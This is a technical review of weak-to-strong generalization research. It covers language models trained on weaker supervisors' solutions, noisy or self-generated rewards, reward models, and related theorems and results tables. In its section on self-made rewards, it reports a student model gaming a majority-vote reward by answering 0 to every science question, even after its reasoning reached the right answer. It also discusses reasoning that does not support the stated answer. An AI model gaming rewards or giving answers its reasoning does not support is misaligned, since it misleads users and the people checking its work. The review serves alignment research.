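| Answers truly right | 46.4 | 63.9 |

Removing Gemma's wrong answers raised the student's score by 17 points, but it was still 10 points below the 56.5% the student reached with four examples in its prompt and no training. The middle row is more surprising. The two students differ by 16 points, even though their training sets contain the same problems and final answers, and almost equal shares of solutions without a faulty step (73.1% and 73.8%).

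Neither definition of label error accounts for that difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Training on its own solutions may also do the student less damage because it changes the student less. In the roommates example, the weak model's solution is one short calculation, while the student's explains the doubling first. With Mistral as the supervisor, the two kinds of agreed solution gave almost the same scores (66.0 and 65.4), so the problem isn't common to all weak supervisors.

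The researchers then repeated the selection on GSM8K and trained the student on both kinds of solution together. With Gemma, selection undid most of the damage from weak training. The student solved 56.0% of the problems, 27 points more than after weak training but no more than with the prompt. A student trained only on its own solutions solved 60.1%, but the researchers preferred the one trained on both kinds because its solutions varied more. In ten attempts, it found a right answer to 85.1% of the problems, compared with 80.1% for the student trained only on its own solutions.

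Later methods select labels differently or avoid the supervisor's text. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns when to trust the weak model, trains the student only on the trusted labels, and reports that students come close to the ceiling on mathematical problems. In one experiment in *SwS* (2025), the student learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, and the weaker model supplies only the final answers. The method drops problems on which the two models consistently disagree. *Allspark* (2026) describes several methods that transfer only what the weak model learned in training. One of them, Direct-OPD, rewards a student's solution by how much reinforcement learning raised the weak model's probability of producing it. Stylistic habits that the weak model had both before and after training should largely cancel out of this reward.

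### Pairing the supervisor's solutions with the student's

In the last stage, Yang and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem from the student. If at least six had the same final answer, they treated that answer as correct. They then paired the supervisor's solution with one of the student's so that only one of the two had that answer, and trained the student to prefer the solution that did. They tried DPO and ORPO, two training methods that raise the probability of the preferred solution relative to the rejected one.

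With Gemma as the supervisor, DPO raised the GSM8K score from 56.0% to 64.5%, the first clear gain over the four-example prompt, although the prompt alone reached 64.1% with carefully chosen examples. On MATH, DPO lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points, while ORPO raised them by 1 to 2.2. On the hardest MATH problems, the ORPO students scored higher than the ceiling model, which was trained to imitate correct solutions but had no preference stage.

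The supervisor's solutions seem to have helped. In a test with Llama2-7b, pairs made only from the student's own solutions lowered the score by 0.2 points, whereas the mixed pairs raised it by 3.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that the student learned to avoid the supervisor's mistakes. But when the supervisor is usually wrong, its solution is usually the rejected one, so the student may only have learned to write less like its supervisor. Rewriting the supervisor's wrong solutions in the student's style before training could distinguish between the two explanations.

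The researchers also tried a newer student, Llama3-70b. On GSM8K and MATH, prompting already brought out most of its ability, and training sometimes made it worse. They therefore moved to OlympicArena, a harder set of science and mathematics problems, with Llama3-8b-instruct as the supervisor. The supervisor solved 11.8% of the 313 test problems. The student solved 12.5% after weak training and 15.7% after the full procedure, a gain of ten problems.

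### Gains from smaller supervisors

The supervisors in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* were small Qwen2.5 models that had been trained with reinforcement learning on MATH, with rewards for right answers. Each wrote one long solution, or *trace*, for every MATH training problem of levels 3 to 5. The main student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained for mathematics. The table gives its scores on four tests. "Right answers only" means the researchers used the answer key to remove traces with wrong answers.

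| | MATH | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B supervisor | 32.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 22.5 |
| 1.5B supervisor | 59.0 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 |
| Student, untrained | 60.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Student, all 0.5B traces | 52.0 | 16.3 | 26.8 | 35.0 |
| Student, 0.5B, right answers only | 69.2 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 42.5 |
| Student, all 1.5B traces | 71.2 | 34.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Student, 1.5B, wrong answers only | 70.2 | 32.4 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
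| Student, 1.5B, right answers only | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.7 | 62.5 |
| Student, LIMO (curated high-quality traces) | 70.4 | 34.1 | 30.9 | 47.5 |
| Student, own reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 42.4 | 38.2 | 57.5 |

The untrained student was already slightly better than the 1.5B supervisor on MATH, yet it gained 11 points from all of that supervisor's traces and almost 19 from those with right answers. The second result nearly matches reinforcement learning on the student itself. (AMC has only 40 problems, so the apparent win there is two problems.)

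Training on unfiltered traces from the smallest supervisor lowered the student's MATH score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The paper's counterpart of PGR, which uses the reinforcement-trained student as the ceiling, is still 0.41 for this result. With the untrained student as the baseline, it is (52.0 − 60.2)/(80.2 − 60.2) = −0.41.

Filtering by true answers is possible only when someone knows them. The supervisors had also learned from true answers during reinforcement learning, probably on much the same problems, so their training traces may be more accurate than their test scores suggest. The supervision was weak in that small models wrote it, but it still relied on correct labels.

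Training on traces with wrong answers also helped. The student's average score on the four tests and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 30.7% to 43.8% when it was trained only on traces with wrong answers, compared with 45.6% on all traces and 50.8% on only those with right answers. The paper's text says that wrong-answer traces alone beat the full set, but its table shows the opposite for this student. For a 14-billion-parameter student with a 7B supervisor, the two sets gave about equal scores (50.3% and 50.0%).

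Some of this gain probably has nothing to do with reasoning. The untrained student scored 14.1% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its answers must have been missing or in a form the grader couldn't read. After training on traces with wrong answers, it scored 35.9%. The comparison has no baseline with worked examples in the prompt, which might have fixed the format without training.

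### Why the two results differ

The choice of baseline explains part of the conflict. The 2025 study measures gains against an untrained student with no examples in its prompt. By that standard, weak supervision with Gemma's GSM8K solutions also succeeded, and it looks like a failure only when compared with the four-example prompt.

The studies also agree that students did far worse when trained on all of a very weak supervisor's solutions than when trained only on right answers. These supervisors were Gemma, which solved 25% of the GSM8K test, and the 0.5B model, which solved 32% of MATH. Results differed between supervisors of middling accuracy. Mistral solved 59.5% of GSM8K and its student 61.3%, while the 1.5B model solved 59.0% of MATH and its student 71.2%. The supervisor's accuracy therefore can't fully explain the results.

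Supervisors also differ in how they learned to write solutions. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* compares supervisors trained with and without reinforcement learning, using the same student model. On AMC, a 32B supervisor without reinforcement learning scored 42.5% and the 1.5B supervisor with it scored 27.5%, but their students scored 40.0% and 52.5% respectively. On MATH, the students scored 67.2% and 71.2%. The paper concludes that a supervisor's explicit reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy.

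That comparison doesn't rule out the student's own ability as an explanation, because even the 32B supervisor without reinforcement learning raised the MATH score by 7 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much more mathematics in pretraining than Llama2-70b, so it may have needed less from its supervisor. But the problem isn't limited to Llama2, since Somerstep and colleagues also saw GPT-3.5-Turbo fall below its untrained score after training on weak solutions. Separating the effect of the student's ability from the effect of the solutions would require training both students on both kinds of solution, which neither study does.

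### Did the early experiments stop too soon?

The 2024 students made two passes over the data on GSM8K and three on MATH. The 2025 students made five according to the paper's main text, or ten according to its appendix. Perhaps the 2024 students would have recovered with more training.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found such a recovery in a related setting. They fine-tuned pretrained models on about 20,000 long mathematical traces for eight passes, testing them during training. Scores on coding, science and instruction following often fell at first and later rose above their starting point, so a test after one pass could make the training look useless or harmful outside mathematics.

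Repeating traces also helped. With training fixed at 640 steps, eight passes over 2,500 traces gave 61.7% on AIME24, a competition test, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000 traces.

This only weakly supports the idea that the 2024 students stopped training too soon. In mathematics, Ren and colleagues saw only brief dips, and only in some settings, whereas Yang's students were trained and tested on the same kind of mathematics. In addition, a stronger model wrote all of these traces, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. Training longer on flawed labels may make the student imitate the supervisor's mistakes more closely.

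Their comparison of training data fits the 2024 failure better. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a sample of the MATH test, after eight passes. The long and short checked solutions come from the same traces, but the short ones leave out the exploratory thinking. The human-written solutions answer the same questions but often skip steps.

| Training solutions | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
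|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 76.8 | 53.7 |
| Long, checked | 95.1 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| Short, checked | 82.4 | 77.4 | 57.9 |
| Short, human-written, mixed quality | 74.8 | 72.5 | 45.7 |
| Long, for a simple arithmetic game | 91.5 | 87.6 | 54.5 |

The mixed-quality solutions lowered every model's score, and further training recovered little or none of the loss. Short solutions that had passed a check did no harm, so brevity alone doesn't explain the drop. The 2024 result is therefore more likely due to poor solutions than to a lack of training.

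Results from the arithmetic game support the other side of the 2025 findings. The game's traces show trial and error, checking and backtracking, but hardly any mathematics. Both Qwen models gained more than 10 points from them, while InternLM, which started lower, gained less than one. In a separate comparison of model sizes, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing even from good traces and kept writing long responses. Useful habits in a trace therefore seem to help mainly student models that already have enough knowledge to apply them.

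### Errors as a source of information

If wrong solutions contain useful steps, one could learn from the point where they go wrong. In early attempts, Yang and colleagues used partly correct solutions but gained little because too many steps were faulty. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, had more success with agents that shop online or do household tasks in a simulation. A weak agent tries each task several times, and the method merges attempts that begin with the same actions into a tree. Where a better and a worse attempt diverge, they form a preference pair for the student.

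In mathematics, 20 + 5 = 25 and 20 + 5 = 24 would form such a pair after the shared step 2 × 10 = 20. The pair shows which step is wrong, unlike a comparison of two unrelated solutions. A student that had learned from expert demonstrations scored 59.7 on the household tasks. It reached 60.4 with random pairs and 61.9 with pairs that shared a beginning. However, the simulation scored every attempt correctly, so the weak agent supplied only the attempts, not the judgement.

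Ye and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With *N* pairs, the student's expected score comes within

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,w)+\log(N/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the score of a superior policy π\*, where *w* is the weak agent, δ the permitted chance of failure and *C* a constant. The theorem assumes that π\* exists and ranks every pair correctly, and that fitting the pairs better also improves the student's actual score. The last assumption contains much of the conclusion. The KL term is the distance from the weak agent to π\*, which isn't the misfit, since that would compare the weak agent with the trained student.

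Small models' errors can also help a large model without any training. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) sorted small models' wrong solutions into types and put examples, with critiques, into a large model's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B scored 84.0% on MATH with this prompt, compared with 80.5% with five correct examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, so the gain didn't come from the weak models alone.

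Their analysis of the errors bears more directly on weak-to-strong training. They ranked error types by frequency in small and large models and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.91 within the Qwen family and 0.88 within Llama, but only about 0.45 across families. If a supervisor and its student make the same mistakes, the student will correct fewer of the supervisor's, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence that an answer is right. However, the rankings don't show how often two models fail on the same problem, because models can make the same types of error on different problems.

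### What an experiment would have to record

None of these studies measured misfit or expansion. Yang and colleagues came closest, measuring two kinds of label error and the share of problems solved in ten attempts, which roughly measures coverage of good responses. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* varied label error by keeping or dropping traces but reported only test scores, and Ye and colleagues also reported only test scores. Wu and colleagues measured how similar the models' errors are, which is relevant to correction but not a direct measure of it. Ren and colleagues had no weak supervisor, so their experiments have no counterpart to misfit or expansion.

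Pseudolabel correction concerns the problems the student trained on, so test scores don't measure it. An experimenter would need four answers to each training problem: the true one, the supervisor's, the trained student's and the untrained student's. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 750 of 1,000 problems and the trained student is right on 200 of those. The student appears to have corrected 200 labels, but if it could already solve 400 of the 750 with a good prompt before training, it lost at least 200 right answers. An experimenter who also recorded which steps are wrong could tell whether the student repairs a faulty step or replaces the whole solution.

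Measuring misfit in the reverse direction requires new samples from the trained student. The forward direction is easier in studies like the 2025 one, where the supervisor wrote one solution per problem by always choosing the most likely token. The forward misfit on those solutions is the student's remaining training loss, summed over the tokens of each solution, which training software normally records. This loss reflects differences in wording as well as in mathematics, so studies would also have to report the share of training problems on which the student's and supervisor's final answers differ.

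## Rewards as labels: training the student on its own attempts

A student that imitates worked solutions also learns their wording, which seems to have caused much of the harm in Yang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments. Training on rewards avoids this because the student writes its own solutions and the weak signal only scores them.

In the usual procedure, the student writes a group of solutions to each problem, often eight, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The student then writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats. The training data therefore depend on the student, and there is no fixed set of pseudolabels.

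### What a reward does to the theorems

Expansion theory needs a fixed labelled sample with an error rate α, and a reward doesn't provide one. Suppose the answer key for the roommates problem wrongly lists 15 instead of 25. Attempts that end in 25 wrongly get a reward of 0 and those that end in 15 wrongly get a 1, but those that end in 30 correctly get a 0. The share of wrong rewards therefore changes as the student's answers change, even though the key stays the same.

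On the other hand, rewards come closer to a premise of the misfit theorem for KL, which requires the student to minimize a divergence averaged over its own texts. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the untrained student $s_0$. The student *s* then maximizes $\mathbb{E}_s[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,s_0)$, where *r* is the reward. This is the same as minimizing the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,w_r)$, to an imaginary supervisor

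$$w_r(y\mid x)\propto s_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This imaginary supervisor is the untrained student with extra weight on solutions with higher rewards. If the rewards are correct and β is 0.5, the weight of each right solution grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. An untrained student that is right 20% of the time therefore gives a supervisor that is right about 65% of the time.

Reverse KL to a real weak model penalizes methods that the weak model would almost never write. The imaginary supervisor $w_r$ avoids this because it keeps the student's own proportions among solutions with the same reward. But the theorem still requires a convex class of students that contains the target. It also compares the student with $w_r$ rather than with the weak model behind the reward, and it doesn't guarantee any gain if the student can match $w_r$ exactly. In practice, β is often close to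 zero, so $w_r$ puts nearly all its probability on whatever earns the reward, and how far the student moves in that direction depends on the length of training.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a student answers the roommates problem with 25 in 40% of its attempts, with 15 in 30%, and with various other wrong numbers in the remaining 30%. Treat the other numbers as one option, and give each option an adjustable score that determines its probability through a softmax. The expected update to the score of answer *a* is then proportional to

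$$p(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),$$

where *p*(*a*) is the answer's probability, *r*(*a*) its expected reward and $\bar r$ the average reward over all attempts. The table shows this update for four checkers.

| Checker | Wrong verdicts | 25 | 15 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0% | +0.24 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Flips 30% of its verdicts at random | 30% | +0.096 | −0.048 | −0.048 |
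| Accepts 15 as well as 25 | 30% | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| Accepts only 15 | 70% | −0.12 | +0.21 | −0.09 |

The random errors shrink every update to 0.4 times its size but don't change its direction, so the student can make up for them with more attempts. In general, a checker that flips a share ε of its verdicts multiplies the update by 1 − 2ε, so the update is zero when ε is 50% and reverses direction above that.

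The lenient checker is wrong as often as the random one, and at first it increases the share of right answers slightly more. But it also increases the share of attempts that answer 15. Once the student writes only 25 and 15, all its attempts get the same reward and learning stops. More attempts wouldn't help, because the checker would repeat the same mistake. So the share of wrong verdicts is not enough to predict what a student will learn, just as a supervisor's accuracy was not enough without knowing whether its errors were scattered or repeated.

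### Learning from eight problems

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of weak reward: correct rewards on very few problems, rewards from a partly wrong answer key, and rewards that the student generates itself. None of these involves a weaker model, so the experiments have no PGR.

The students were Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by present standards. Some of the Qwen models had been pretrained on another trillion tokens of mathematical text. The domains were mathematics, science and two computer-generated graph puzzles. For each model, the researchers kept only problems that it solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. Every student therefore already had some coverage of good responses, and the results don't show what happens without it.

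In the setting with the least data, the student trained repeatedly on the same eight problems for 496 updates. The researchers called a run *saturated* at the first update where the average training reward reached 99% of its maximum for that run. When all attempts at a problem get a reward of 1, none is above average, so there is little left to learn from. The table shows gains in percentage points from the start of training to saturation.

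| Training domain | Student | Saturation step | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | MATH-500 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | MATH-500 | 32.1 |
| Mathematics | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | MATH-500 | 10.8 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | SCP-Hard | 14.5 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | SCP-Hard | 6.4 |
| Science | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | SCP-Hard | 1.8 |
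| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | Largest Island | 19.8 |
| Graph puzzles | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | Largest Island | 1.8 |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | Quantum Lock | 8.3 |
| Graph puzzles | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | Quantum Lock | 10.1 |

(The paper's appendix gives 42.6 instead of 32.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500.)

The Llama models quickly learned to answer their eight training problems but usually improved much less on new ones, which suggests memorization. How fast a model saturates doesn't exactly predict how much it gains, though. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated well before its mathematical counterpart and still gained at least as much on MATH-500. On Quantum Lock, the Llama model gained more than Qwen despite saturating five times as fast. Saturation can be a sign that a run has stopped being useful, but it is observed during training and can't be checked beforehand.

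Another difference is that the Qwen students were base models, while the Llama students had already had instruction tuning, because the Llama base models didn't reliably follow the required format. Part of Qwen's gain may therefore come from better formatting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised its average score on MATH-500 by 29.7 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by only 2.6 points, so it mostly learned to solve reliably what it could already solve sometimes. Llama's share of problems solved at least once rose by 18.8 points, so less of its gain came from solving the same problems more reliably.

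### Wrong answer keys and self-made rewards

For the second setting, Rahman and colleagues randomly chose a share γ of 2,048 problems and replaced each correct answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. The errors were random across problems but consistent within each problem, like those of the checker that accepts only 15.

A student can still benefit if what it learns on one problem carries over to others. If every problem resembles the one in the example and the updates carry over completely, the average push towards right answers is 0.24(1 − γ) − 0.12γ, which stays positive until two thirds of the answer key is wrong. If nothing carries over, the student memorizes the wrong answers.

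The results roughly fit this picture. Most models were little affected when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong answers, while the Llama models did worse from 50%. Qwen also did worse from 50% on the graph puzzles. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same whatever the share of wrong answers, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

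However, some Qwen models improved even when almost all of the answer key was wrong. Under the example's assumptions, training on such a key pushes the student away from right answers. At least part of the improvement therefore probably came from something other than correct rewards, such as better formatting or more use of familiar reasoning. This makes Qwen's tolerance of noise weaker evidence of error correction than it appears.

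In the third setting, the student produced its own rewards. With *majority vote*, an attempt scored 1 if its answer matched the most common of 16 answers. With *self-certainty*, an attempt scored higher when the student's next-token predictions were more confident. Majority vote helped only the Qwen math models, and self-certainty eventually made performance collapse in every case.

If the most common answer is wrong, rewarding the majority answer makes it even more common. The student can also raise its reward by making all its answers agree. Qwen2.5-3B learned to do this on science problems, where it gave the final answer 0 regardless of the question. In one case, it answered 0 just after its reasoning had reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams.

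### Does the reasoning support the answer?

Early saturation may occur because the student tries too few approaches. To test this, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o group 16 solutions to each problem by strategy, and computed a diversity score from the groups. Llama had a higher diversity score than Qwen on the mathematics training problems but generalized worse.

This is weaker evidence against diversity than it looks, because the score mainly measures how evenly the student uses its strategies. With *K* strategies in use, it is

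$$\frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1},$$

where *H* is the entropy of their shares. A student that uses two strategies eight times each scores 1. A student that uses one strategy 13 times and three others once each scores 0.33, although $e^H$, the effective number of strategies, is about 2 in both cases.

Rahman and colleagues favor an explanation based on *reasoning faithfulness*, meaning that the written steps support the final answer. If the correct answer is 25, a solution that says "10 + 5 = 15, so the answer is 15" is faithful but wrong, while "10 + 5 = 15, so the answer is 25" is right but unfaithful. The researchers took 16 solutions to each of eight training problems at several points in training, and had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether each solution supported its answer fully, partly or not at all. Its judgments agreed well with those of two other models (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 1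 is perfect agreement), but the researchers checked this on only 16 solutions at each of three training steps, all from one student.

On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers had reasoning that supported them. But on science, all the models had high faithfulness, and on the graph puzzles Llama's was about as high as Qwen's. Faithfulness alone therefore separated success from failure only in mathematics, while diversity among faithful solutions fitted the results in all three domains. This is plausible, since a student with several sound methods has more to choose from, but the evidence comes from a handful of models, and the paper reports no correlation between diversity and the size of the gains.

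The researchers also tried to repair a failing model. They used Llama3.2-3B-Base either as it was or after pretraining it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with either long reasoning traces or only the final write-up. After that, they applied reinforcement learning with each kind of weak reward: eight problems, an answer key that was 70% wrong, or majority vote.

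| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final write-ups only | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Extra pretraining, final write-ups | little or no gain | modest gain | little or no gain |
| Reasoning traces | modest gain | no clear gain | modest gain |
| Extra pretraining, reasoning traces | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

The traces also made the reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation. That supports the explanation but doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause, because the student may also have learned mathematics and habits such as checking its work from the long traces. The researchers kept only traces with correct final answers, so the student had seen tens of thousands of checked solutions before it learned from weak rewards. Such solutions may not exist for problems that people can't solve.

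### Passing on what reinforcement learning changed

A weak model can also provide the reward, as it does in Direct-OPD. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compare the weak model before reinforcement learning, $w_0$, with the same model afterwards, *w*. The student maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim s}\left[\ln\frac{w(y\mid x)}{w_0(y\mid x)}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,s_0),$$

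and the best possible solution is

$$s(y\mid x)\propto s_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{w(y\mid x)}{w_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Here is what this does to final answers when β is 1:

| | 25 (right) | 15 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model before | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Weak model after | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Student before | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Student after | 84% | 4% | 12% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the weak model's probability of giving the correct answer, 25, and cut its probability of giving the wrong answer 15 by a third. Multiplying the student's probabilities by the same factors, then rescaling them to sum to 1, raises its accuracy from 70% to 84%. Training the student to imitate the weak model after reinforcement learning would have lowered its accuracy to 40%.

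The log-ratio equals the weak model's original reward, up to scale and a constant for each problem, if the weak model is the exact optimum of training with a positive KL penalty. But Feng and colleagues set that penalty to zero when they trained weak models themselves, so for those models this equality only motivates the method. The implementation is also approximate because it scores only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position and ignores how a token affects later ones.

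They tested the method on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The weak model was JustRL-1.5B. Reinforcement learning had raised its score from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 problems and from 24.0% to 37.5% on the 2025 problems.

| Student | AIME 2024: before | AIME 2024: after | AIME 2025: before | AIME 2025: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
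| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B improved even though they were already better than the weak model. With a much stronger teacher, which scored 72.5% on AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B gained 10.7 points, about as much as with JustRL, so what the teacher had learned seems to matter more than how good it was. Each competition has only 30 problems, so even with 32 attempts at each, the scores are weak evidence about other kinds of mathematics.

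In the most informative baseline for the theory, R1-Distill-7B was trained to match the finished weak model on the student's own solutions. This minimizes the reverse KL divergence, as the misfit theorem requires, except that the divergence is approximated using only likely tokens. The student's accuracy fell from 56.7% to about 50%, slightly below the weak model's 51.3%. The theorem allows this because it bounds a loss rather than accuracy and doesn't guarantee any gain over the student's starting point. So using the reverse KL was not enough to preserve what the student already knew.

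Another baseline ran reinforcement learning directly on R1-Distill-7B. Training the 1.5B model for the same number of steps and transferring the change gave better results on AIME 2025. Training the small model for 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 A100 processors, compared with 320 hours for the larger model. The transfer added about four hours on eight processors.

The reward was less reliable on long solutions. In one test, students trained on the first 2,000 tokens of their solutions averaged 48.8% on the two competitions, while those trained on the first 6,000 averaged 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the later parts of a strong student's solution are unlike anything the weak models would write, so the log-ratio there can be large but meaningless. A similar problem could arise if the student used a good method that the weak model used badly, since reinforcement learning might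 have taught the weak model to avoid that method.

The small model had learned from correct answers, as in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*. The experiments show that a student can benefit from what a weaker model learned, but they don't test whether the student would correct errors in the rewards used to train the weaker model.

### Is pretraining the precondition?

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that weak-to-strong gains in language models depend on pretraining. In their theory, the correct output is $f(v_*\cdot x)$, where *x* is the input, *f* is a known nonlinear function and $v_*$ is a direction the student must find. The supervisor uses a wrong but related direction. Pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most, which helps if that direction is close to $v_*$.

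Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction. In high dimensions this is almost perpendicular to $v_*$, and for the difficult functions in the theory the student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels. With pretraining, it can start close enough for the labels to pull it towards the target. After *T* steps, its expected squared distance from $v_*$ is at most

$$a^T(2-2\tau)+(1-a^T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right),$$

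plus a term that vanishes in high dimensions. Here τ is the minimum initial alignment with $v_*$, φ limits the supervisor's bias, μ is the strength of the pull, δ the step size, G the size of the gradient noise, and *a* is slightly below 1. Training moves the bound from its starting value towards a floor that is higher for a more biased supervisor.

The bound doesn't directly compare the student with its supervisor, and the student may be closer to the target before training. In one simulation, the supervisor had an alignment of 0.5 with the target, and the successful students started at 0.7 or 0.9. Their initial squared distances from the target were 0.6 and 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the supervisor. But in another simulation, a student that started behind its supervisor overtook it with a suitable step size.

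The language-model experiments don't test text generation. Yao and colleagues trained 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, to judge which of two responses was more helpful or harmless. The labels came from a 1B model of the same family. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, while students from later checkpoints beat them by margins that grew and then levelled off. The researchers leave mathematical reasoning and code to future work.

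They also found that checkpoints did better when a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from their internal representations. Across the first 50 checkpoints, classifier accuracy explained 44% to 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy. This close relationship is unsurprising because the student was itself a linear layer on a frozen model, and it might be weaker for a student that has to write solutions.

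The two studies agree that pretraining on relevant material matters, but they identify different preconditions. Yao and colleagues require a representation from which the right judgement is easy to learn. In Rahman and colleagues' Llama experiment, extra mathematical pretraining was not enough, and the student also had to learn to write out reasoning that supported its answers. A model might represent the difference between correct and incorrect solutions well but still rarely write a correct one.

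The checkpoints could help separate these explanations. For each one, researchers could measure how well a linear classifier recognizes correct solutions, how often the model solves a problem in 16 attempts and how faithful its reasoning is. They could then train every checkpoint with the same flawed rewards and see which measurement best predicts the gain.

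## Preference pairs as labels: what the theory says about reward models

The rewards in the previous experiments mostly came from comparing a final answer with a key. A reply to a request for advice has no final answer to check, so developers usually ask people which of two replies is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. Each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so the classification theorems can be stated for reward models without changes. However, some of the theorems' premises fail because people disagree and because a reward model has to express every preference through a single score per response.

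### Two responses, two classes

A reward model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a reward model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, the probability that A is preferred is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Training raises the probability assigned to the preferred response in each pair by minimizing −ln σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one). This is logistic regression on score differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

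We can treat the prompt and both responses as one input with two classes, "A is better" and "B is better". A pseudolabel is the supervisor's probability that A is better, and the misfit compares two such probabilities instead of two distributions over whole texts. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes weak-to-strong reward modelling in these terms, with reward models as the supervisor, student and ceiling.

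*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* uses the supervisor's scores only to decide which response is chosen and which is rejected, so the student can't tell whether the scores were close or far apart. These hard labels also make the reverse KL infinite for any student that isn't completely certain, so the misfit theorem for reverse KL isn't useful here.

### When raters disagree

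If 70% of people prefer A to B, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats that probability as the truth about the pair. The misfit theorem allows this because its target can be any probability distribution, but expansion theory gives every input one true label. The majority's preference could serve as that label, but if a dataset records only one person's choice per pair, researchers can't tell which choices match the majority's.

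Disagreement also lowers every measured accuracy. If all pairs split people 70 to 30, a model that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen rater only 70% of the time. In the following example, the models are less than perfect:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Agreement with one random rater | 58% | 62% | 66% | 0.5 |

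PGR stays the same because the noise shrinks both gaps by the same factor. But the gap between supervisor and ceiling falls from 20 points to 8, so chance variation in the student's score changes PGR more. The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally contested, whereas real models probably make more mistakes on the more contested pairs. Still, the calculation suggests that noisy test labels alone would not make PGR low on average.

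### Neighbours of a preference pair

A natural neighbour of any preference pair is the same pair in the opposite order, which has the opposite label. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that under the Bradley–Terry formula, swapping the responses flips the prediction. A reward model therefore never gives the two orders the same label, so it is not robust at any input by the definition in expansion theory.

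Changing the definition to require opposite labels for swapped pairs would not help the student correct anything. A reward model supervisor that wrongly scores B above A makes the same mistake in either order. Its wrong labels would have no correctly labelled neighbours, so *c* would be 0.

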